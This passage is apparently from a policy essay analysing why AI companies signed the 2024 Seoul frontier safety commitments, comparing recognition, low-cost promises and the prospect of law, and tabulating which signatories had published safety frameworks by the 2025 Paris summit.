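Abbott and colleagues also warn that support can make an organisation harder to steer. From the 1990s, European governments helped their national banks to grow. Once the banks were large and international, they depended less on their home governments, and in the early 2010s many lobbied to move supervision to the European level. An AI company that gains customers and influence partly through official recognition may need that recognition less later. Abbott and Snidal (2010) also acknowledge in *International regulation without international government* that endorsement does not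 repair a badly designed scheme. They cite the Global Reporting Initiative, which publishes standards for corporate reporting but does not monitor or enforce their use.

### Why a company might sign and not comply

In a simple model, a company decides first whether to sign a commitment and later whether to comply with it. Let R be the value of recognition to the company and S the cost of signing, such as legal advice and executives' time. The company signs if R is greater than S. Let C be the cost of complying, p the chance that someone exposes a breach, and L the loss the company would then suffer. The company complies only if p × L is greater than C.

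Suppose, using invented numbers, that R is 10, S is 1, C is 6 and L is 20, all in millions of pounds, and that p is 0.2. The company signs because 10 is greater than 1. Breaking the promise then costs it an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than the 6 it would spend on complying, so it breaks the promise. It ends up with an average of 10 − 1 − 4 = 5, compared with 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 if it had complied.

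Now suppose the government doubles its praise, so R is 20. The company gets 15 if it breaks the promise and 13 if it complies, so it still breaks it. Recognition that the government gives in full at signing is no reason to comply, because the company keeps it either way. More praise can persuade more companies to sign without changing what any of them does afterwards.

A government can change the second decision by making breaches easier to detect, or by holding back some of the recognition until the company delivers. In the second case, the company complies if p × L plus the amount held back is greater than C:

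| Invented case | Cost of complying | Expected loss if exposed | Recognition held back | Does the company comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0 | No |
| Twice as much praise at signing | 6 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0 | No |
| Breaches easier to detect | 6 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Some recognition paid on delivery | 6 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 3 | Yes, since 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Promise to withhold a valuable model | 200 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 3 | No |

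Stricter checking can deter a company from signing, because a company that looks ahead considers the later costs first. Suppose that recognition is worth only 6. At the original chance of exposure, signing costs 1 and breaking the promise has an expected cost of 4, so the company still signs. If the chance rises to 0.5, complying costs less than breaking the promise, but signing and complying together cost 7, so the company does not sign. Potoski and Prakash describe the same trade-off between a demanding club and a large one.

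The model leaves out people who keep promises because they think they should. Potoski and Prakash discuss a sociological account in which firms learn from one another what counts as proper behaviour, and these norms largely take the place of penalties. That could well matter in a small industry whose safety researchers know one another. The model also assumes that governments give recognition only once, whereas a series of summits could let them give it repeatedly. A company that ministers praise in May would then risk being left out the following February if it broke its word. This is probably the best argument for expecting the Seoul method to work, but it depends on the hosts being willing to leave a company out.

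### Promises at earlier summits

The most encouraging precedent is the series of Nuclear Security Summits that US President Barack Obama launched to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. The organisers of the first, in Washington in April 2010, encouraged each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific action their country would take or had recently taken. Countries offered about 60. The pledges were not legally binding, but leaders expected to meet again two years later and discuss their progress.

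The share of pledges that countries had kept rose quickly. It was about 60% after a year, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (2015), a foundation that helped fund the count. Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, put it at about 80% in February 2012, a month before the second summit. In a later report for the same two organisations, Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, put it above 90% by the time the leaders met. Some governments may have hurried to finish before the meeting, as we would expect if they wanted recognition, or the later count may have been more generous.

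These figures somewhat overstate the method's success. Countries chose their own pledges, and some pledged things they had already done. Chile's promise to give up its 18 kilograms of highly enriched uranium counted as kept, although the material had left the country before the summit. Britain pledged to ratify a treaty against nuclear terrorism that it had ratified seven months before the summit. The United States and Russia promised to sign a protocol on plutonium and signed it at the summit itself. Other pledges were far more substantial. Ukraine removed all its highly enriched uranium by 2012, but with American financial and technical help that Cann and colleagues expected to exceed $60 million, so recognition was not its only reward.

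The counts also cover only the specific national pledges, known as house gifts. All 47 countries at the first summit had endorsed a communiqué and a work plan too, but Cann and colleagues did not try to track those, partly because of caveats such as "as appropriate". The same phrase appears repeatedly in the Seoul commitments. The Seoul promise to publish a framework by a fixed date is specific, like a house gift, but much of the rest is closer to the communiqué.

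The Christchurch Call is a closer match in one respect, because companies signed it. New Zealand and France launched it in May 2019, two months after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. It is a set of voluntary commitments to remove terrorist and violent extremist material from the internet, and its first supporters were 8 companies, 17 governments and the European Commission, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Christchurch Call to eliminate terrorist & violent extremist content online* (2019). According to Tech Policy Press' *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation should be governed by its multistakeholder community*, the two governments negotiated the text with large technology companies and consulted civil society groups only once it was final.

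The Call's record is much harder to measure. In May 2022 its civil society advisory network began a trial evaluation of a few supporters, but published only a summary after consulting the Call's secretariat and some of the governments concerned. Newstalk ZB's *Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports* describes pressure on the network to withhold criticism of member countries, and quotes a former participant who had resigned because the work had become "a waste of our time". A spokesperson for the Call said the network itself had decided to publish a summary. Either way, the episode points to a weakness in official recognition. A government that has praised its partners may not want anyone to show that they fell short, because the failure would embarrass the government too.

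### What this view predicts about Seoul

If recognition motivated the companies, we would expect them to have published most of their frameworks in the weeks before the Paris summit, when attention was greatest and lacking one was most embarrassing. We would also expect companies without an established reputation for safety to have made a real effort to deliver, because they had the most to gain from being on the list. Those that missed the deadline should have faced some visible penalty, such as criticism from a minister or the loss of an invitation. If the hosts welcomed them as warmly as the rest, companies could expect to lose almost nothing by breaking the promise.

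Compliance should also be better where outsiders can check it. We should therefore expect more companies to have published a safety framework than to have published a good one, and evidence that they followed it to be scarcer still. Compliance should weaken if later summit hosts lose interest in safety, or if a company's home government stops caring whether it has a framework, even if the promise doesn't change. Recognition is least likely to secure the pause commitment, because withholding a leading model could cost a company far more than official praise is worth.

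## The case that the promises cost the companies little

A company's signature shows what official recognition can secure only if the company gave something up to get that recognition. Sceptics doubt that the companies at Seoul gave up much, for two reasons. Some argue that the promises were so undemanding that companies would have signed for almost nothing. Others argue that recognition was worth a good deal, but that governments granted all of it at signing and kept nothing back to make the companies deliver. People often combine these arguments, although they conflict on whether recognition has any value.

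### Promising what companies already did

According to METR, AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. Several signatories presented the Seoul commitments as a continuation of work they were already doing, rather than as a sacrifice. In the UK government's press release, Anna Makanju of OpenAI said the commitments would spread practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, traced his company's work on responsible AI back to 2016.

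Climate pledges show how misleading such promises can be. ECGI's *When corporate climate promises don't match the numbers* (2025) reports that companies with low emissions are far more likely to promise cuts than heavy emitters. Every company that made a pledge could therefore keep it while total emissions rose. Similarly, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before they signed, so having them in place by the Paris summit would be no evidence of the summits' influence.

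That leaves thirteen signatories for which existing practice is a weaker explanation. Sceptics argue that these companies could meet the commitment by writing very little. Stein-Perlman's *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post written when the companies signed, was fairly favourable and rated the promise as more real than almost any other kind. But he observed that people mostly noticed whether a company had a safety plan and paid almost no attention to its contents, so they might not notice if a framework was "basically meaningless". He also thought that most of the signatories had no staff working on problems such as testing for dangerous capabilities. Those companies would have had to hire specialists to produce a serious framework, but somebody could have written a vague one in a few days.

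The Guardian's columnist went further and doubted that the Seoul agreements were detailed enough to show who was trying to follow them. That is too harsh on the frontier commitments, because they set a fixed deadline. Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a better objection in the same article. She found it "problematic" that companies would decide both what was dangerous and what to do about it.

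A company that promises to continue an existing practice gives up the freedom to stop quietly. After the Seoul summit in May 2024, for example, OpenAI could no longer shelve its framework without breaking its word to the governments at Seoul. But the commitments let companies revise their approach if they announce the change publicly and give reasons, so signing constrained the leading developers only slightly.

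### Recognition paid in advance

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, published its grades for the sixteen signatories nine days after the Paris deadline. Its programme manager, Jimmy Pham, warned at the time against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through. On this view, the signatures are good evidence that companies value recognition, but governments granted it too early.

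The timing at Seoul fits this account. On the day the companies signed, the British government published their names, called them "the most significant AI technology companies around the world" and printed statements from their executives. Its list did not separate companies that already had a framework from those that had only promised one. When the government added four companies to the list in February 2025, it recorded no other change to the page. The new companies were also recognised when they signed, and in the simple model of signing and complying, recognition at that point gives a company no reason to comply.

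The government could have listed only companies whose frameworks it had seen, but it would then have had three names to announce in May 2024 instead of sixteen, none of them Chinese or Emirati. Sunak wanted to announce a "world first", and the signatures gave him one whether or not the companies later kept their promises. Both sides got most of what they wanted on the first day, which may be why neither insisted on a stricter arrangement.

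Some critics thought companies had been rewarded even earlier, with standing and influence at Bletchley. On 30 October 2023, two days before that summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. They called the summit a closed-door event preoccupied with the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted ministers to deal with harms that people already suffered, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans and biometric surveillance. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group accused the government of letting businesses that profit from AI set its agenda.

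If the critics were right, the companies received benefits more useful than praise, and none depended on keeping a promise. Their executives sat with ministers while governments decided which risks deserved attention, and the agenda focused more on future models than on products already on sale. *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, a law firm's account of Bletchley by Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown, notes that no regulators attended. It also reports that Sunak rejected the idea that companies should have to prove their systems safe, and said that monitoring and testing were mainly the government's job. He meant to assure people that companies would not "mark their own homework", but his position also relieved them of the burden of proof.

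The letter is better evidence of who was left out than of what the companies gained, because its signatories wrote before the summit began and many of them wanted the seats that others had received. It is also not obvious that a company would choose an agenda about whether its products might help someone make a biological weapon. Still, the letter identifies a benefit that governments would find hard to take back, since a minister who removes a name from a list cannot undo a year of meetings.

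### What happened in two older programmes

The sceptics' best evidence comes from outside AI. The US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, after the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% in a decade. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged every chemical company's reputation. Members of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But they set their own targets and assessed their own progress, much as the Seoul signatories set their own thresholds and run their own tests. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. The association could expel members but had never done so.

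King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the Responsible Care programme worked. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the EPA between 1987 and 1996. Of those firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

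Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Members improved no faster than non-members. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, so it doesn't establish that the programme did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could point to real improvement in its industry even though King and Lenox found no sign that membership had sped up its own progress.

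Heavy polluters joined Responsible Care, while clean firms made the climate pledges. The polluters had the most to gain from a better name, which supports the argument that companies sign for recognition and then keep that recognition without changing what they do. King and Lenox describe membership as a possible "smoke screen" that makes good and bad firms look alike. Membership is also a kind of insurance, because after an accident a member can say it was following accepted practice. An AI developer could use a published framework in the same way.

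The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, requires even less of its members. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive supporting principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. It must then report on its progress each year, but the UN does not verify the reports, and until 2009 it removed members only after four years without one. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, studied 2,950 US companies, 42 of them members, from 2000 to 2010. They used ratings that count a company's "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a written human rights policy, separately from its "concerns", such as hazardous waste or labour abuses among its suppliers. A company can acquire most strengths cheaply, but removing concerns is expensive.

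After joining, members gained about 1.1 strengths relative to companies that stayed out, but also about 0.5 concerns. The increase in concerns appeared in every version of the analysis, including one that compared each member with five non-members of similar size and profit. Members took inexpensive steps while getting worse on the expensive ones. For an AI developer, publishing a safety framework would count as a strength, while holding back a dangerous model would be an expensive step.

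The exact figures deserve little weight because the study included only 42 members. Raters may also look harder at a company once it has joined, and so find more to criticise. Berliner and Prakash tried to allow for this and got a similar result, but the model they used to do so could not control for permanent differences between companies.

Other programmes have done better. Berliner and Prakash cite a study in which members of the EPA's 33/50 programme cut their toxic emissions more than other companies. They also report that Responsible Care's members began to pollute less than non-members after the programme introduced outside monitoring in 2005. The programme's name and industry had stayed the same, so the monitoring probably mattered. Andrew King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners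 or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance. The Seoul commitments resemble Responsible Care before it introduced outside monitoring.

### Fewer companies and more journalists

AI companies should find it harder to ignore their promises than chemical companies did. There were sixteen signatories, compared with 160 in the chemical industry's programme, and a reporter could check all their websites in an afternoon. The chemical industry's own polls had found that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless firm could escape notice, but OpenAI, Google and Meta are too well known for that. King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" need to impose the penalties in a voluntary programme, and mention the press as a candidate.

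It was harder for outsiders to be "informed" about AI developers in 2024 than about American chemical plants. The plants had to report their emissions every year, which made King and Lenox's study possible, and King and Lenox thought similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. No AI developer had to publish a yearly figure for how much its models would help someone build a weapon. Press attention should therefore have more effect on whether companies publish than on what they do afterwards.

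### When a cheap promise becomes costly

Defenders of undemanding programmes reply that easy entry can be deliberate. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *United Nations Global Compact* summarises their argument that easy entry attracted enough members for the Compact to claim legitimacy, and that a written commitment is worthwhile because it exposes a company to scrutiny. In Deen's *Bluewashing Has Become a Very Risky Business* (2010), Georg Kell, who ran the Compact, said that companies could no longer safely use the UN's blue flag to cover a poor record. Kell had an obvious interest in believing this, and the ratings that Berliner and Prakash analysed, which run to 2010, give little sign that members felt much at risk.

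The reply is stronger for Seoul, where the promise had a deadline. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, said in the British press release that the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework alongside other companies" in France. After that, a critic could quote Hoffman and ask to see the framework, instead of only saying that Inflection ought to have one. The Midas Project could grade all sixteen companies against one standard because they had signed the same text. An employee who objects to a rushed release can also cite the company's own threshold, which is harder for managers to dismiss than a personal worry.

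The harm to a company depends on what happens after someone quotes the promise. A few days of bad publicity may well be worse for the company than writing a framework, but they are much less damaging than keeping a leading model off the market. A company that sees the conflict coming can also revise its framework first.

### Late, thin or missing

The two sceptical arguments lead to different expectations about the Paris deadline. If a vague document was enough, nearly every signatory should have published one on time, because writing it took little effort and failing to publish would be awkward. The newcomers' frameworks should be thin, and the three companies that already had frameworks should have changed them little. If the companies had instead gained their recognition as soon as they signed, some should have published late or never, and still kept their place on the official list. Missing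 frameworks would count against the view that companies signed only because the promises were easy to keep.

On either account, a promise should last until it threatens to delay a valuable model. A company close to its threshold would then raise the threshold, reinterpret it, or restrain itself only if its rivals did the same. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July 2026 outside reviewers had concluded that four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pause commitments. The sceptics would have more trouble explaining a company that had no framework before Seoul, built up a serious testing team to write one, and then held back a profitable model because of its own threshold, although no law required it to.

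## The case that the prospect of law did the work

In May 2024, no law required any company to publish a safety framework, but politicians in several places were working on rules that might. The third explanation of the Seoul signatures is that companies made voluntary promises because they expected binding rules and wanted to prevent them, shape them or prepare for them. On this view, official recognition matters only where law may follow, because a good reputation with ministers is useful mainly to a company they might soon regulate.

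### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists call this effect the "shadow of hierarchy". Hierarchy means a government's power to command by law, and its shadow is the influence that power has on companies before it is used. Héritier and Eckert (2008) applied the idea to self-regulation by European industry in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*. They observe that politicians increasingly rely on companies to shape policy in technically complex fields, because the companies know more. These officials have little to bargain with unless they can threaten to legislate. If they can, the industry has a choice between writing rules it can accept and waiting for rules from people who understand the business less well.

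The threat of legislation has to be credible, but credibility may not be enough. Meyer studied intermodal transport, in which the same containers move by road, rail and water. The industry believed the European Commission's threat to legislate, and EU institutions had considerable control over the private rule-making, yet the threat did not have the effect the theory predicts. One failure in an industry so unlike AI hardly refutes the theory, but it does mean that pointing to pending laws isn't enough to explain why sixteen companies signed.

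One difficulty is that a law applies to a whole industry, so the threat of one gives a company a reason to keep its promise only if its own behaviour affects the chance of the law passing. Take the invented company from the earlier model, which would spend £6 million on keeping its promise and expects to lose £4 million by breaking it. Suppose a law would cost it £100 million, and that the chance of the law falls from 50% to 30% if every signatory keeps its word. That fall is worth 0.2 × 100 = £20 million to the company. But its own compliance might lower the chance by only one percentage point, which is worth £1 million. Breaking the promise would then lose it £5 million in total, which is less than the £6 million it would spend on keeping it, so it breaks the promise and relies on the others to make the law less likely. If every signatory reasons this way, they all break their promises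 despite the threat.

A government can get round this by treating one company's failure as the failure of the whole arrangement. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published in February 2024, came close to this. Ministers wrote that they would consider legislating only if they were not "sufficiently confident" that "all relevant parties" would implement voluntary measures effectively. Read literally, this means that one company's failure to produce a framework could help lead to a law that applies to every company. If the other signatories complied, each company's own compliance would then be worth the full £20 million.

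Preparing for a law is simpler, because it doesn't depend on what other companies do. If a law requiring the same work is 90% likely, writing a framework now saves an expected 0.9 × £6 million = £5.4 million later. The net cost of keeping the promise falls to £0.6 million, well below the £4 million expected loss from breaking it. So when a law is nearly certain, even a company that has done none of the work yet can keep its promise cheaply.

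### Four laws in prospect

The signatories faced four main legal prospects between mid-2023 and the Paris summit. Two of them advanced on 21 May 2024, the day the companies signed. The Council of the EU's *AI Act* (2024) announced that EU ministers had given the Artificial Intelligence Act final approval. That evening the California Senate passed a bill, SB 1047, by 32 votes to 1, according to Economic Security California Action (2024), a group that sponsored it. The timing was probably a coincidence, but both texts had been public for months, so companies deciding whether to sign could anticipate them.

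The European Parliament had added general-purpose AI to the Act in June 2023. Negotiators then singled out models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that only a handful exceeded at the time, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*. Developers of these models would have to assess and reduce severe risks. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Final Approval of Ground-breaking EU AI Act* (2024), stresses that the Act also applies outside the EU, so an American company that wants European customers has to comply.

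US President Joe Biden signed an executive order in October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required American developers to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, but only for systems more advanced than any that then existed. The requirement was binding, but a company could comply by reporting information, without having any thresholds or plan to stop.

SB 1047 came closest to turning the Seoul promises into law. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced it in February 2024. According to CalMatters (2024), it applied to companies that spent $100 million training a model or $10 million modifying one. They would have had to test whether the model could enable attacks on infrastructure or help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, and to write a safety and security protocol. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have given the state's attorney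 general access to the unredacted protocol. The bill passed its final vote in August by 29 to 9, a narrower margin than in May, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

In Britain, the prospect of law came from the opposition. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, had responded to the Bletchley Declaration by calling for binding requirements on developers. By early 2024 Labour was ahead in the polls and promising a "stronger regulatory framework", as the law firm Baker McKenzie informed its clients in *United Kingdom* (2024). Sunak called an election on 22 May, the second day of the Seoul summit. Labour's manifesto then promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" with the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in July in the King's Speech, which set out its plans, but it had introduced no bill by the Paris summit.

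| Law or bill | On 21 May 2024 | On 10 February 2025 | Signatories it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Final approval that day | In force, with duties on general-purpose models due in August 2025 | Mistral AI, and any other signatory offering a general-purpose model in the EU |
| US executive order | In force | President Trump had revoked it three weeks earlier | The nine American companies, if they trained a large enough model |
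| California's SB 1047 | Passed the state Senate that evening | Dead since Newsom's veto in September 2024 | Any company spending enough on a model |
| Labour's promised UK law | Policy of an opposition party leading in the polls | Policy of the government, with no bill | The few developers of the most powerful models |

The prospect of law had therefore changed a good deal between the signing and the deadline. The American order had been revoked, the Californian bill had been vetoed, and Labour was hesitating to legislate. Only the EU Act was more certain than before. California's governor had set up a working group after the veto, which led to a narrower bill in 2025, but no company could count on that in February.

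### Using promises for and against a law

By May 2024, companies had little reason to be confident that voluntary promises would head off law. Leading developers had made commitments to the White House in July 2023, and the executive order followed about three months later. Senator Scott Wiener used existing promises to argue for his bill. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by his office, he called it a light-touch measure that "codifies commitments" the largest companies had already made. A company that signs a voluntary text gives legislators a draft for a law, and will find it harder to argue later that the contents are unreasonable.

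Companies could also use the summits to argue against a bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that rules should come from the federal government and cited the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration and the companies' commitments to the White House. This is the most direct evidence that a signatory saw summit agreements as useful in resisting a binding law, though Kwon was objecting only to a state law. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Wiener also agreed that Congress would be the better place to legislate, but thought it too paralysed to act.

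Not every signatory resisted the bill. CalMatters lists Anthropic among its supporters, along with Elon Musk, who runs xAI. It would be odd for a company to sign at Seoul to avoid binding rules and then support such rules three months later. Anthropic may have wanted to shape the law instead. It already had a framework, so a legal duty to write one would have been less of a burden for it than for a rival starting from nothing.

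### Which signatories had most reason to publish

If the prospect of law motivated the companies, those exposed to several of these laws should have had more reason to publish a framework than those exposed to none. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were probably exposed to all four. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI may have been too, depending on how large their own models became. IBM and Inflection were American, but the executive order would have applied to them only if they trained far larger models than they had so far. Mistral's home market was the EU, and Cohere would come under the Act if it sold there.

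Naver, Samsung, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were the least exposed to the four laws, none of which would have applied to them unless they offered models in Europe or spent enough to come under the Californian bill. They did face some law at home. South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, and China already regulated generative AI services, though mainly to control their output.

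Leaving aside the three companies that already had frameworks, the most useful comparison is between companies that started from nothing:

| Explanation | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI | G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Companies wanted recognition | Publish, though the list adds less to a famous name | Publish something serious, because they gain most from the list |
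| The promises were easy to keep | Publish something thin | Publish something thin |
| Governments gave the recognition at signing | Have little reason to publish | Have little reason to publish |
| Companies expected law | Publish something they can use under the coming rules | Publish late or never |

The two Emirati companies are the best test between the explanations, because they should have made a serious effort if recognition motivated companies, and very little if the prospect of law did. A good record among the large American companies would be weaker evidence for the legal view, because they were the most exposed to law but also had the most money, specialists and journalists watching them. Mistral is useful because it was much smaller but was based in the EU, where the surest of the four laws applied. If it published nothing by February 2025, supporters of the legal view would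 have to explain why, perhaps by arguing that it wanted to wait until the EU's detailed requirements were settled.

The two explanations also predict different timing. A company hoping to head off SB 1047 needed to look responsible before the bill was vetoed in September 2024, and had less reason to afterwards. A company preparing for the EU Act was working towards August 2025. Neither had any particular reason to publish in the weeks before the Paris summit, when the recognition view predicts a rush.

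### Britain's refusal to legislate

The obvious objection is that Britain was telling companies at the time of both summits that it did not intend to legislate soon. A week before Bletchley, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate", called this a point of principle, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. Computer Weekly reported that Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee in February 2024 that "lurching towards legislation" could "bind our hands". A government trying to frighten companies into making promises is unlikely to have said these things.

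The official policy was less relaxed than the speeches. In the February 2024 paper, ministers predicted that every country would eventually need binding measures, and discussed aiming them at the small number of companies with the most powerful models. But they would legislate only if they lost confidence in voluntary measures, found existing powers inadequate, and concluded that a law would not unduly dampen innovation or competition. The companies do not seem to have been alarmed. In her foreword, Donelan listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the supporters of the UK government's approach.

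Even a determined British government would have had limited leverage. *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out that companies might leave a market of Britain's size rather than accept rules they did not already follow. It suggests that fear of losing investment, particularly from America, may explain why Labour hesitated once in office. Kyle, by then technology secretary, spoke of dealing with companies that were outspending the entire British state on innovation and called for "a sense of humility".

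Defenders of the legal explanation reply that the threat of legislation did not have to come from the summit's host. OpenAI and Google sell the same models in Britain, the EU and California, and each can use one safety framework to answer questions from legislators in all three. This argument is persuasive for the large American developers but less so for G42 or Zhipu, which signed the same text with much less to fear from any of these laws and so probably had another reason.

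If this reply is right, European and Californian legislators deserve the credit for putting pressure on companies, and Britain and South Korea for contributing a common text, a list of names and a date. Those contributions could still be valuable, since neither the EU Act nor SB 1047 gave companies any reason to publish by February 2025. But the hosts would have been relying on a threat they did not control and could not preserve when Newsom vetoed the bill and Trump revoked the order.

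## Which companies had published a framework by the Paris summit

Nine of the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul had published a finished safety framework by about the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Three of these, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, predated the Seoul commitments. xAI had a draft at around the same time as the summit. IBM and Samsung Electronics published documents that fit the commitments only loosely, and Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu did not produce a framework.

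The most useful record is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index that links to each company's document. METR says that listing a document does not endorse its substance. In March 2025, a month after the summit, METR counted twelve companies with a framework. Ten were original signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had signed only days before the summit.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives the publication months of the three oldest frameworks and of Magic's, which came out in July 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* dates Naver's to 2024. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* counts at least twelve companies that had published or announced frameworks, over half of them in 2025. If these are the same twelve that METR lists, five of the frameworks predate 2025, so the other seven must all date from that year.

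| Original signatory | Document | First published | Timing | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Before Seoul | Version 3.4 by November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Before Seoul | Version 2 by December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Before Seoul | Version 3.0 by December 2025 |
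| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 | Between Seoul and Paris | No update listed by December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | By 8 February 2025 | Between Seoul and Paris | Fuller version by June 2026 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By 8 February 2025 | Between Seoul and Paris | No update listed by December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By 8 February 2025 | Between Seoul and Paris | No update listed by December 2025 |
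| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | About 9 February 2025 | Between Seoul and Paris | No update listed by December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Around the deadline | No update listed by December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft in February 2025 | Draft around the deadline, final version after Paris | Final in August 2025, updated by June 2026 |
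| Samsung Electronics | AI Safety Framework, for on-device AI | By March 2025 | Unclear | No framework for frontier models listed by December 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of existing governance practices | By March 2025 | Unclear | No framework for severe risks listed by December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | None | – | – | No full framework by June 2026 |
| Zhipu | None | – | – | None by June 2026 |
| Inflection AI | None since Seoul | – | – | None by December 2025 |
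| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | – | None by December 2025 |

Some of the February dates are less certain than the table suggests. METR dates the post announcing its index to 8 February 2025, and the post's summary names eight companies, including Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, but METR may have edited the summary later. Amazon's file name appears to record a final edit on 9 February, and xAI's is dated 20 February. Companies also replace files, so a late date doesn't prove that nothing was online earlier. Cohere's file name gives only the month. METR's summary omits Cohere, but it also omits Naver, whose framework had been public since the previous year, so the omission doesn't prove that Cohere hadn't published.

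The clustering of publication dates matters more for judging whether these companies took the promise seriously than whether a framework came a few days early or late. Of the thirteen signatories that left Seoul without a framework, only Naver is known to have published one in 2024. Most of the others that published one did so in the last weeks before the deadline, as one would expect if the summit date mattered to them.

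Publication varied within countries as well as between them. Of the two Emirati signatories, G42 had published a framework and the Technology Innovation Institute had not. Seven of the nine American companies had at least a draft. Mistral, the only signatory from France, which hosted the summit, had published no framework or draft.

### Drafts, summaries and phones

xAI's document is the hardest to classify. METR labelled it a draft in March 2025, and xAI described in it the thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. In its favour, the Seoul text asks companies to publish a framework and doesn't say that the framework must be final. A draft also lets outsiders see what a company is considering. But a company that publishes a draft hasn't yet promised to follow it, and the purpose of the framework was to show how the company would keep its commitments. Stelling and colleagues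 date the final version to August 2025, six months after the deadline. It seems fairest to record xAI as late.

Samsung's framework covers on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other product instead of in a data centre. Such models have to be small, so they are unlikely to match the most advanced ones. Samsung had not published a frontier framework, though it could reasonably say that it didn't need one because it had no frontier model and its framework covered the models it did have.

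IBM's document has the words "AI safety and governance framework" in its title. In March 2025 METR mentioned it, along with Samsung's, as a "similar" document published in response to the Seoul commitments. In its later index, however, METR says that IBM summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for managing severe risks. The later description seems the better guide, because the companies had promised a framework "focused on severe risks". On that basis, IBM did not keep the promise even on the lenient reading.

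Someone who excludes IBM by applying this test strictly could make a case for excluding Cohere too, although METR counts it. Cohere's framework deals mainly with risks to its business customers, such as malware, insecure code and illegally discriminatory outputs. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere declined to cover radiological and nuclear risks, or models that copy themselves, because it considered the research on them too immature. The framework does cover serious harms, including malware and child sexual exploitation, but these fall short of the catastrophes that ministers discussed at Seoul.

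Inflection may already have published a safety policy when it signed the Seoul commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) cites an Inflection page called "Our policy on frontier safety", which is probably the company's answer to the British government's request before Bletchley. If that answer counted as a framework, Inflection would have met the deadline before it signed. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had also answered the request, and all three later published new documents, so they evidently didn't think their old answers were enough. METR doesn't count Inflection's answer as a framework.

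### The Midas Project's stricter test

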